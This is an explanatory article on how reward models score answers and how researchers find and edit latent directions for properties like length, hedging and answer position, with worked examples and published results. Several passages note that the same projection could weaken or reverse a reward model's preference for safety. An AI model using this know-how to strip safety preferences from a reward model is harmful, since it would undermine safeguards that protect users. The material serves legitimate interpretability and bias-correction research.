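# Editing what reward models value: latent directions and the risk to safety-tuned models

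## What is a reward model, and what is a direction inside it?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher the more likely people are to prefer that answer. AI developers use this number to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Researchers call the language model in the last step the policy. They have also begun to edit reward models themselves, for instance to remove a bias toward long answers. Whether a similar edit could make a reward model stop rewarding safety depends on how the network computes its score.

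### From comparisons to a score

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Training then needs a way to turn these comparisons into scores.

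The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It gives every item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and supposes that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If we write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, the $r_i$ become ordinary scores that can take any value. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_j}$ then gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{with } \sigma(z) = \frac{e^{z}}{1+e^{z}}.$$

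Training looks for the network parameters that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. That is the same as minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the network gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.70. Equal scores give each answer a probability of 0.5, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Each pair's influence on the parameters scales with the size of the loss's slope, $1-\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This is 0.18 when the pair is ranked correctly and 0.82 when it is ranked wrongly, so the network learns more from pairs it ranks wrongly.

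The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. Rafailov and colleagues show that even adding a different amount for each prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs held back from training, its calibration and its downstream effects.

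The labels also don't record why annotators preferred an answer. If the preferred answers tend to be both longer and better, the loss falls whether the network learns to reward length or quality. A reward model can therefore come to value things that nobody intended.

### The reward head

Most reward models are language models with a new last layer. The network turns the prompt and answer into a hidden state, a list of numbers, at each token (a word or piece of a word). The reward head takes the hidden state at the final token and computes

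$$r = w \cdot h + b.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers. The vector $w$ holds $d$ learned weights, one for each number, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The constant $b$ is the same for every text. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) leaves $b$ out, which doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry loss because $b$ cancels in the difference between any two rewards.

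This is the default design, and large recent models share it. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model with a linear head on its last hidden layer. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) instead uses a small two-layer network as its head, which reduces 2,048 numbers to 512, sets the negative ones to zero and then computes a score. An edit that shifts $h$ by a given amount changes the score equally for every text if the head is linear, but with the two-layer head the change depends on the initial value of $h$. Some developers also prompt a language model to compare two answers and write a verdict. Such a judge has no reward head, so an edit that relies on $w$ can't be applied to it.

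### Where the score goes

In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser nudges the policy's weights towards answers that score higher. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without it the policy could wander off into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are no longer accurate.

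In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the system shows the user the one the reward model scores highest, without training any model. Rejection sampling also generates and scores several answers per prompt, typically 10 to 30 or more according to Lambert, but then uses the highest-scoring answers as training data. The training data depends on how those answers are chosen. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the best answer per prompt keeps all five prompts, while taking the five highest scores overall drops one prompt and keeps two answers to another. The second rule compares scores across prompts, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine how scores for different prompts should compare.

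Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, add automated red-teaming (using software to search for prompts that make a model misbehave) to the list of uses. They argue for correcting flaws in the reward model itself because one correction then serves all these uses. A harmful change to the reward model would also affect all of them.

### The judge and the writer

A reward model scores text, while a policy writes the text that users see. The two are easy to confuse, partly because they often begin as copies of the same network. Editing a reward model changes a chatbot's answers immediately only if the system uses that reward model to choose among candidate answers. Otherwise, the edit reaches users only after someone trains a policy on the edited scores or on data filtered with them.

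How much of an edit could get through training? On paper there is an exact answer, because the objective above has a known solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lower one answer's reward by $\delta$ relative to another's, and its odds against the other shrink by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a loss of a single point cuts the odds about sevenfold. A small change in reward can thus make a large change in behaviour when $\beta$ is low. The starting policy still counts, though, since the formula multiplies its probabilities and doesn't replace them. An actual training run need not reach this optimum.

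Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reads the same formula backwards. Solve it for the reward and you get

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The difference goes into the Bradley–Terry loss, and the developer can train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen answer relative to the reference copy and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit reward gap is $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.14$ and the loss is about 0.63, only a little better than the coin toss. Under DPO, the same network is both policy and reward model. It has no reward head to edit, so changing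 what it values requires changing the preference data or the policy.

### Directions in the hidden state

A hidden state in a large model has thousands of numbers, and a single one seldom means anything to a human reader. The linear representation hypothesis is one way to interpret hidden states. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes it as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to linear directions in the space of hidden states. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts that subtracting the vector for "women" from the one for "men" gives a result close to "king" minus "queen". *Beyond the Black Box* also cites Marks and Tegmark, who found a direction that separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives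 one possible formal version of the hypothesis, in which a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present in the text.

Two numbers are enough to see how this works. Suppose a reward model represents correctness along the direction $(1, 0)$ and length along $(0.6, 0.8)$, and its head has weights $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$. A long, correct answer with two units of correctness and one of length has the hidden state

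$$h = 2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8),$$

and scores $2.6 + 0.4 = 3.0$. A short answer that is just as correct sits at $(2, 0)$ and scores 2.0. By the Bradley–Terry formula the long answer should win 73% of comparisons, and the whole of that lead comes from length. One can read the same thing off the head directly: $w \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = 1$, so each unit of length is worth one point.

The two directions in this example are not at right angles, so a measurement along one also picks up some of the other. The short answer has no length component, but measuring it along the length direction gives $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, all of which comes from correctness. Deleting everything along $(0.6, 0.8)$ would therefore delete some correctness too. A different vector, $(0, 1.25)$, measures length alone, giving exactly 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short one.

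Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this distinction in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One is that adding a property moves the hidden state by a fixed step. Another is that some weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers recovers the property. The step and the weights look interchangeable because both are stored as lists of $d$ numbers, but they transform differently when the coordinates change. Evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the other. The reward head is a set of weights, and the direction for length is a step.

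The hypothesis has limits. Some features need more than one dimension. For example, models can represent days of the week and months of the year as circles, which no single direction can capture. The most relevant evidence for reward models comes from Fein and colleagues, who tested linear corrections on five of them. The corrections mostly reduced biases about length, expressed uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list, though by different amounts in different models. They did not reduce the tendency to side with the user, because its direction overlaps with signals that the reward model needs. It seems safest to treat linearity as a good first approximation for some properties and to check it for each new one, since evidence for a "length" direction doesn't establish that a "harmlessness" direction is reliable.

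### What a sparse autoencoder does

To use a direction one must first find it, either by comparing texts that differ in a chosen property or by letting a second network propose candidates. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network of the latter kind. It rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large stock, each with its own direction. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use a version that works as follows:

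$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ computes an activation for every feature, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ rebuilds the hidden state $h$ as $\hat{h}$ from the remaining activations ($b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset). Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Because only a few features can be active at once, each has to be useful on its own, and researchers hope each will therefore stand for something a person can name.

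We can add a third feature, politeness, to the earlier space of two numbers, along $(0, 1)$. Suppose K is 1, the offset is zero, and the encoder takes the dot product of the hidden state with each direction. For the hidden state $(1.3, 1.5)$, the activations are 1.3 for correctness, 1.98 for length and 1.5 for politeness. The SAE keeps only the largest, length, and the decoder returns $1.98 \times (0.6, 0.8) \approx (1.19, 1.58)$, which misses the original by a squared error of about 0.02. Two numbers can therefore represent three named properties, provided that few of them occur together, but the SAE discards whatever else was in the hidden state. Zhang and colleagues use 16 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, that comes to 65,536 features, of which 192 may be active at a time.

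They then train the reward head on the features, so that the score becomes $r = \sum_i z_i w_i$, with one interpretable term per active feature. A feature for calculations and programming received a positive weight, and one for harmful advice received a negative weight. GPT-4o labelled each feature by describing what the passages that activated it had in common. These labels deserve some caution, because the feature labelled "ethical considerations" also activates on a stock closing line that invites the user to ask further questions, and the one for derogatory language activates on a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

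### A tool without a view on values

People can deliberately adjust features they can interpret. Zhang and colleagues picked out the feature most closely tied to safety and multiplied its weight in the reward head by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety-related prompts rose, and other scores barely changed. They present this as a way to adapt a reward model to changing preferences. Their edit makes the model value safety more, but a constant below one would make it value safety less. The formula for $r$ doesn't distinguish flaws from safeguards, so the person doing the edit has to decide which is which. Even for length, Fein and colleagues had to decide what would count as a bias, and they settled on the rule that wordiness alone should never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. In their impact statement, they discuss flattery, overconfidence and favouritism towards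 particular writing styles, but not the possibility that someone might use the same correction against a preference worth keeping. The arithmetic allows this, but it can work in practice only if the property lies along a direction that someone can find, the edit leaves the rest of the reward model usable, and a policy learns from the result.

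## How is the direction for a behaviour found?

People editing a reward model usually start with a named property, such as hedging, and need a corresponding direction in the hidden state. They can get one directly from texts that differ in that property. Others start with preference data, look for directions that track people's choices, and then work out what those directions represent.

### Contrast pairs and the difference of means

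To find a direction for hedging, Fein and colleagues wrote two answers to each benchmark question. Both give the same answer, but one opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other states it outright. The reward model reads each version, and the researchers record the hidden state that feeds its reward head. They then compute

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert},$$

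where $\bar h^{+}$ is the average hidden state of the hedged answers and $\bar h^{-}$ that of the direct ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives $p$ length one. So a set of paired texts goes in, a single vector comes out, and nothing needs training.

Here is the calculation for two invented questions and a hidden state of two numbers:

| | Hedged | Direct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
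| Question 1 | (1.0, 2.3) | (2.0, 0.5) | (−1.0, 1.8) |
| Question 2 | (−1.0, 2.3) | (0.4, 0.9) | (−1.4, 1.4) |
| Average | (0.0, 2.3) | (1.2, 0.7) | (−1.2, 1.6) |

Dividing the average difference by its length, 2, gives $p = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$. With the reward head $w = (1, 0.5)$ from the earlier example, $w \cdot p = -0.2$. Each unit of hedging therefore lowers the reward by 0.2 points, and the average hedge of two units lowers it by 0.4. Real reward models penalise hedging too. In the five that Fein and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one.

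Pairing answers to the same question matters more than the formula. Suppose the only hedged text came from question 2 and the only direct text from question 1. The difference would be $(-3.0,\ 1.8)$, and the head would appear to deduct 0.6 points per unit of hedging, three times as much as before, because the differences between the questions would no longer cancel. For their length direction, Fein and colleagues therefore compared two correct answers to each maths question, a short one (171 words on average) and a long one (477). The method doesn't need much data. In one test, they fitted the length direction on 293 prompts.

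Fein and colleagues chose this construction because it had ranked first at detecting concepts on an existing benchmark, AxBench. Its main drawback is that somebody has to think of the property beforehand, so a bias that nobody suspects gets no contrast pairs. *BiasReducer* (2026) has the same drawback because, although it contrasts preferred with rejected answers, it works from a predefined list of attributes.

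### Searching the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds thousands of directions, called features, without supervision, and researchers must then pick out the few that matter. In 2024 interpretability researchers did this for an open preference model with about seven billion parameters. They trained SAEs on six of its layers, with roughly 32,000 features each, and selected the 2,000 preference pairs with the largest gap in reward. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the reward, using a linear approximation that takes little compute. They kept the top 300 features, deleted them one at a time to measure the actual change in reward, and named them by reading the texts where deletion changed the reward most.

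One feature responded to the phrase "I don't know". Deleting it raised the score of an answer containing the phrase from 4.79 to 6.02 but did not change the score of the rejected answer, where the feature was inactive. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses or raised it for a polite reply to thanks. The features found explained only part of the differences in reward.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, replace the estimate of each feature's effect with a count. They feed a prompt and its chosen answer to a chat model, take the last token's hidden state at one layer, and pass it through a ready-made SAE to see which features are active. They do the same for the rejected answer. Each feature $j$ then gets a score

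$$s_j = \mu_j^{\text{chosen}} - \mu_j^{\text{rejected}},$$

where each $\mu_j$ is the share of answers on which the feature is active. A feature active on 700 of 1,000 chosen answers and 400 of 1,000 rejected ones scores 0.30. Liu and colleagues keep the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest. They take the dot product of the hidden state with each of these 256 directions, and a small network turns the results into a reward. Built on the chat model Gemma-2-9B with about 1,000 labelled pairs, this reward model ranked 94.4% of held-out pairs correctly on the safety dataset SafeRLHF.

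The count ignores how strongly a feature fires. A feature that is active on nearly every answer, but twice as strongly on the chosen ones, scores near zero and is excluded. The directions also come from a chat model, so they show what that model represents about the answers, not what an existing reward model rewards. Someone editing a reward model would have to run the comparison on that model's hidden states, as the SAFER method does for safety features.

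SparseRM works without names for its features, but a person deciding what to edit needs them. A language model can name the features, as GPT-4o did for Zhang and colleagues.

### Splitting preferences into basis directions

Both approaches so far treat the annotators as a single judge. People disagree, though, and Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, try to separate what a population shares from what varies between its members. Their input is a set of preference pairs that records who made each choice, together with the hidden states of an existing reward model. They write user $u$'s reward as

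$$r_u = h^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

The columns of $V$ are a small number of basis directions, usually eight. The weights $\bar w$ are shared by all users, and $\delta_u$ is user $u$'s deviation from them. Training fits all three at once with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a penalty that keeps the resulting directions short. The weights can be negative. If the shared weights on two basis directions are $(1, 0.5)$ and one user's deviation is $(0, -1)$, that user has weights $(1, -0.5)$ and dislikes something that most people like.

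The columns of $V$ are arbitrary, so each one can't be read as a separate value. For example, take basis directions $a$ and $b$ with weights 1 and 0.5. The directions $a+b$ and $b$, with weights 1 and −0.5, give the same total, so the rewards don't change even though the weight on $b$ has changed sign. Only the combined directions have a definite meaning: $V\bar w$ for the population and $V(\bar w + \delta_u)$ for each user. Eldagla and colleagues prove this in general and report only the combined directions.

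On Community Alignment, a preference dataset from five countries, the fitted model ranked about 67% of held-out pairs correctly, three percentage points better than the original reward head. All of that gain came from the shared direction, since setting every $\delta_u$ to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the noise. To test whether the method can detect individual preferences at all, the researchers invented 60 users with known and conflicting tastes. For these users, individual directions reached 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. The method can therefore find strong individual preferences, although even in this favourable setting it matched only about half of the users to the right direction. Weaker preferences, or ones encoded differently, could still be present in the real data. For now, the method's practical output is one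 unlabelled direction for a whole population.

### Checking a candidate

Any two groups of texts have a difference of means, so obtaining a vector doesn't show that it represents the behaviour. A basic check is whether the direction separates new texts. The worked example only shows that $p$ separates the texts that produced it. Their dot products with $p$ are −0.8 and 0.48 for the direct answers and 1.24 and 2.44 for the hedged ones, so a cut at 0.84 sorts them perfectly. Fein and colleagues ran a harder check on RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark of reward models. They removed the hedging direction, collected the cases where the original and edited reward models preferred different answers, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The answers that the edited model preferred were significantly more hedged, which suggests that the direction isn't specific to the template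 that produced it.

Held-out data can't reveal a flaw they share with the training data. Eldagla and colleagues found such a flaw in the released code for LoRe, an earlier method for fitting personal reward models. The code stored rejected answers with added brackets and quotation marks, but chosen answers as plain prose. Held-out accuracy was about 98%, but fell to about 59% once they formatted both kinds of answer the same way.

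A property can also be easy to read from the hidden state without affecting the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a case in which a simple linear test could recover the moral framing of a text from a model's hidden state, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. Researchers therefore also change the hidden state along the direction, leave the rest of it alone, and check whether the reward changes. For a linear reward head, $w \cdot p$ already shows whether it will, but a change at an earlier layer requires rerunning the rest of the network.

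An effect on the reward isn't enough either, because almost any vector has a nonzero dot product with $w$. The useful comparison is with directions picked at random, and for SparseRM it is sobering:

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

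Random directions lose only 1.4 to 2.9 points. Most of the accuracy seems to come from measuring the hidden state along many directions, whichever they are, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features capture what people value. However, Liu and colleagues report that a policy trained on data filtered by the selected features scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF, against 78.7% when the filter used the whole hidden state. They attribute this to features that generalise better to new text. Training a policy on data filtered by the random directions would show whether the choice of features explains the improvement.

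To interpret their population direction, Eldagla and colleagues built difference-of-means directions for eleven concepts, including confidence, helpfulness and formatting, and measured the cosine of each with the population direction (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Seven of the eleven exceeded a baseline of 10,000 random directions. That baseline is easy to exceed, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016. The reported cosines were around 0.03 to 0.08, and a concept direction with a cosine of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the population direction's squared length.

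The cosine between two directions is a poor guide to how similarly they score answers. On Community Alignment, the population direction had a cosine of 0.05 with the original reward head, which is close to a right angle, but their scores had a correlation of 0.75. This can happen when hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, because two vectors that share a small component along a high-variance direction will rank answers similarly.

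### When a trained direction overstates its effect

One can also train a direction, without contrast pairs, to have as large an effect as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz show why this effect can be misleading. They run a language model on two inputs and copy part of the hidden state from one run into the other. For comparison, they also copy the whole hidden state, which involves no training and transfers everything the model computed at that point. Copying only a trained direction often shifts the output further than copying the whole state, even though the direction is just part of that state.

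The worked example shows how. Going from a direct to a hedged answer changes the hidden state by $m = (-1.2,\ 1.6)$ on average and the reward by $w \cdot m = -0.4$. Copying only the component along a unit vector $d$ changes the reward on average by

$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot m).$$

For the difference-of-means direction this gives $-0.2 \times 2 = -0.4$, the same as the whole change. A search for the largest possible drop would instead find roughly $d = (0.97,\ -0.23)$, which gives −1.32. This makes hedging appear to lower the reward more than three times as much as it does, because copying $d$ alone leaves out the rest of the hidden state, which would have raised the reward by 0.92.

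Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the excess in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search, a standard method that trains a direction to produce a target output. Just before the output, the trained directions had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of copying the whole hidden state, depending on the model. When they changed only the training objective, to match the whole-state effect instead of maximising the effect, the directions' effects differed from it by a median of 3%. Inside six smaller models, the trained directions exceeded the whole-state effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At about 4,300 locations, they changed the output even though copying the whole hidden state had no significant positive effect. Differences of means stayed close to the whole-state effect, at 0.88 times its size in total.

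None of these were reward models, and the interventions copied parts of hidden states, whereas an editor would delete or rescale them. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their numbers don't carry over to such uses. The geometry does apply to a linear reward head, as the example shows, but we can't infer from this study how large the excess would be there. Even so, if someone trained a direction to produce a large shift in reward, that shift is weak evidence that they have found "the harmlessness direction".

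### Labels, correlated properties and split features

An automatic label describes the passages that activate a feature, not its effect on the reward. Researchers can check a label by writing new texts that fit it, along with near misses. The 2024 researchers did this for a feature that seemed to track repetition. Deleting it had a large effect on the reward for exact repeats, a small effect for paraphrases and none for unrelated answers, so "repeated wording" is a fair label, unlike "repeated ideas".

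Language models also write many of the contrast texts, so a direction with a sensible name may depend a good deal on which model wrote its examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting texts for six concepts. The cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.67 across the concepts. It was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, which means the two repetition directions pointed partly opposite ways, although both sets of text looked correct on inspection. Sampling noise doesn't explain the gap, because directions from two halves of one model's texts agreed closely.

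Properties that tend to occur together are harder to separate. Among the eleven concept directions, those for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, so deleting everything along one would remove about 96% of the other's squared length. Part of this overlap may come from the texts, since a model asked to write a safe answer will often mention values too. Better contrast pairs could separate such concepts, but only if the reward model represents them separately, and sometimes it may not. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which answers that exploited a reward model's bias toward flattery occupied nearly the same region of its hidden states as answers that exploited its bias toward length. A detector trained on either kind also detected the other.

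SAEs have the opposite problem, because they can spread one property over several features. Deleting the main repetition feature in the 2024 preference model did not remove the penalty for repetition. A further search found a second feature, active on punctuation after repeated text, which had a cosine of only 0.14 with the main one. Deleting both evened out several of the scores. For web addresses, deleting the top five features still left a gap. Fein and colleagues also note that smaller or differently trained reward models can encode the same bias along more than one direction. A difference of means is less affected by splitting because it combines every feature that differs between the two groups of texts, but this means it also includes differences unrelated to the property being studied.

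## How is a direction removed, weakened or strengthened?

Someone who has found a direction can edit along it in the hidden state just before the reward head, in the head's weights, or in the hidden states of earlier layers. If the head is linear, the first two edits are the same. In each case, a single number, the strength of the edit, determines whether a preference shrinks, disappears, reverses or grows.

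### The arithmetic of an edit

A reward model might have a hidden state with two numbers, the first for correctness and the second for length, and a head with weights $w = (1, 0.8)$. A short correct answer at $(1, 0)$ scores 1.0. A long wrong answer at $(0, 2)$ scores 1.6, so it ranks higher.

Null-space projection deletes the part of the hidden state that lies along a direction $p$ of length one. With an adjustable strength $\alpha$, the edited hidden state is

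$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The product $p \cdot h$ measures how much of the property the text has, and the formula subtracts a share $\alpha$ of it. For the length axis $p = (0, 1)$, full removal leaves the short answer at $(1, 0)$ and moves the long one to $(0, 0)$. Their scores become 1.0 and 0, so the correct answer scores higher.

Applying the head to the edited hidden state gives

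$$w \cdot h' = w \cdot h - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)(p \cdot h) = \big(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

The last expression is an ordinary reward with a new set of weights. Projecting the hidden state before a linear head therefore has the same effect as changing the head once and leaving the hidden state alone. In the example, the weight on length becomes $0.8\,(1-\alpha)$:

| Strength α | Weight on length | Short correct answer | Long wrong answer | Preference for length |
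|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 | amplified |
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | unedited |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | weakened |
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | removed |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.8 | reversed |

The correct answer moves ahead once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.375, so a partial edit can be enough to fix a ranking. Replacing $p$ with $-p$ changes nothing, because $p$ appears twice in the formula. Full removal works whether the head rewarded the property or penalised it.

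All of this assumes that the direction is right. Suppose the contrast texts were careless, the longer answers were also the more correct ones, and the resulting direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Then $w \cdot p = 1.24$, and full removal leaves

$$w' = (1, 0.8) - 1.24\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.256,\ -0.192).$$

The two answers now score 0.256 and −0.384, so they are ranked correctly. But the edit also removed about three quarters of the weight on correctness and made the model penalise length. Checking only the pair that prompted the edit would not reveal that a long correct answer at $(1, 2)$ scores −0.128, below the 0 for a short wrong one at $(0, 0)$.

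### Length, hedging and position

Fein and colleagues applied full projection to five reward models. Three come from Skywork's second series and build on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also builds on Llama-3.1-8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, an earlier type of language model.

The length test measured how often each model scored a correct answer to a school maths question above an incorrect one. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, about as long as the concise correct answers and much shorter than the long ones. A model without a length bias should do equally well with concise and long correct answers.

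| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before → after | Long correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% came from a preference for long answers. Its accuracy was about chance when the answers were of similar length, and after the edit it is about chance in both cases, because removing a bias can't add mathematical ability. The four newer models had the opposite bias and penalized long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. The same projection reduced both biases, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not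 statistically significant.

The results for hedging were more uniform. Before the edit, hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks. After the edit, the effect ranged from a 2-point drop to a 4-point gain. Fein and colleagues think a reward model should prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one, and the edit also weakened this preference. On questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer, it had preferred the direct version at least 93% of the time on every benchmark, but after the edit it did so 59% to 74% of the time. On questions it got wrong, the preference for directness fell further, to between 23% and 51%. The edited model therefore prefers direct answers less strongly, but its preference depends more on whether it can answer the question.

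Correcting for position bias takes several directions, one for each answer position from A to D. These directions overlap, so subtracting each one in full would remove the shared part more than once. Fein and colleagues therefore first apply the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which removes from each direction whatever it shares with the ones before it. On multiple-choice maths questions, the edit cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions of the correct answer from 27.7 points to 4.3. The other models changed much less. AllenAI-Llama-8B's spread fell from 10.8 to 7.9 on the same questions but rose from 6.1 to 7.5 on another benchmark, and Skywork-Llama-8B's barely changed on any benchmark.

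### How strong should the edit be?

Full removal was the default in these tests. Fein and colleagues varied the strength in one further experiment, on stated confidence. They appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to an answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then computed the rank correlation between that label and whether the model could pick the right answer. A higher correlation means that the model rewards confidence when confidence is justified. The edit removed the directions for the three labels at different strengths:

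| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

No single removal strength suits all five models. Full removal doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half in the two Llama-based models. Those two had started with the highest correlations, so the confidence directions probably carried useful information that full removal destroyed.

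*BiasReducer* (September 2026) includes a rule for choosing the strength. The method leaves the hidden states alone and changes only the head. It first trains an encoder resembling a sparse autoencoder on the differences between chosen and rejected answers, and reserves one coordinate for each of seven properties: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Training ties the length coordinate, for instance, to differences in word count and to rewrites that deliberately lengthen or shorten an answer. The direction for property $a$ is then the covariance

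$$C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a),$$

which records how each number in the hidden state varies together with the property's coordinate $z_a$. The edited head is

$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a,$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Scaling $C_a$ to length one turns this into the earlier formula, with $\lambda$ in place of $\alpha$. Because $C_a$ is a covariance, the strength also has a direct meaning:

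$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_a(\lambda) \cdot h,\ z_a) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Cov}(w \cdot h,\ z_a).$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, half of the link between the reward and the property remains. At $\lambda = 1$ none remains, and at $\lambda = 2$ the link is as strong as before but has the opposite sign. A negative $\lambda$ would strengthen the original link.

The method tries twelve strengths from 0.125 to 2. For each, it measures how far the scores move on average and how much accuracy the edited model loses on 13,172 held-out preference pairs. It then picks the strength that moves the scores most without reducing accuracy by more than two percentage points. If no strength stays within that limit, it leaves the property unedited.

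This rule doesn't aim for $\lambda = 1$, so an edit can go past removal and reverse a preference. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the final edit for one benchmark used a strength of 1.5 on length, which turns a preference for long answers into a milder preference for short ones. For another benchmark, the strength on length was only 0.5. The budget also limits the strength of some edits. In an eight-billion-parameter model, a strength of 1 chosen without regard to the budget raised accuracy on one benchmark by 22.8 points, compared with 9.2 points within the budget.

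The choice of direction matters even more than the strength. A direction that reconstructs a property well can still have little effect on the reward. When the researchers replaced the covariance direction with the direction the decoder uses to reconstruct the same coordinate, the average gains fell to about half a point on each benchmark.

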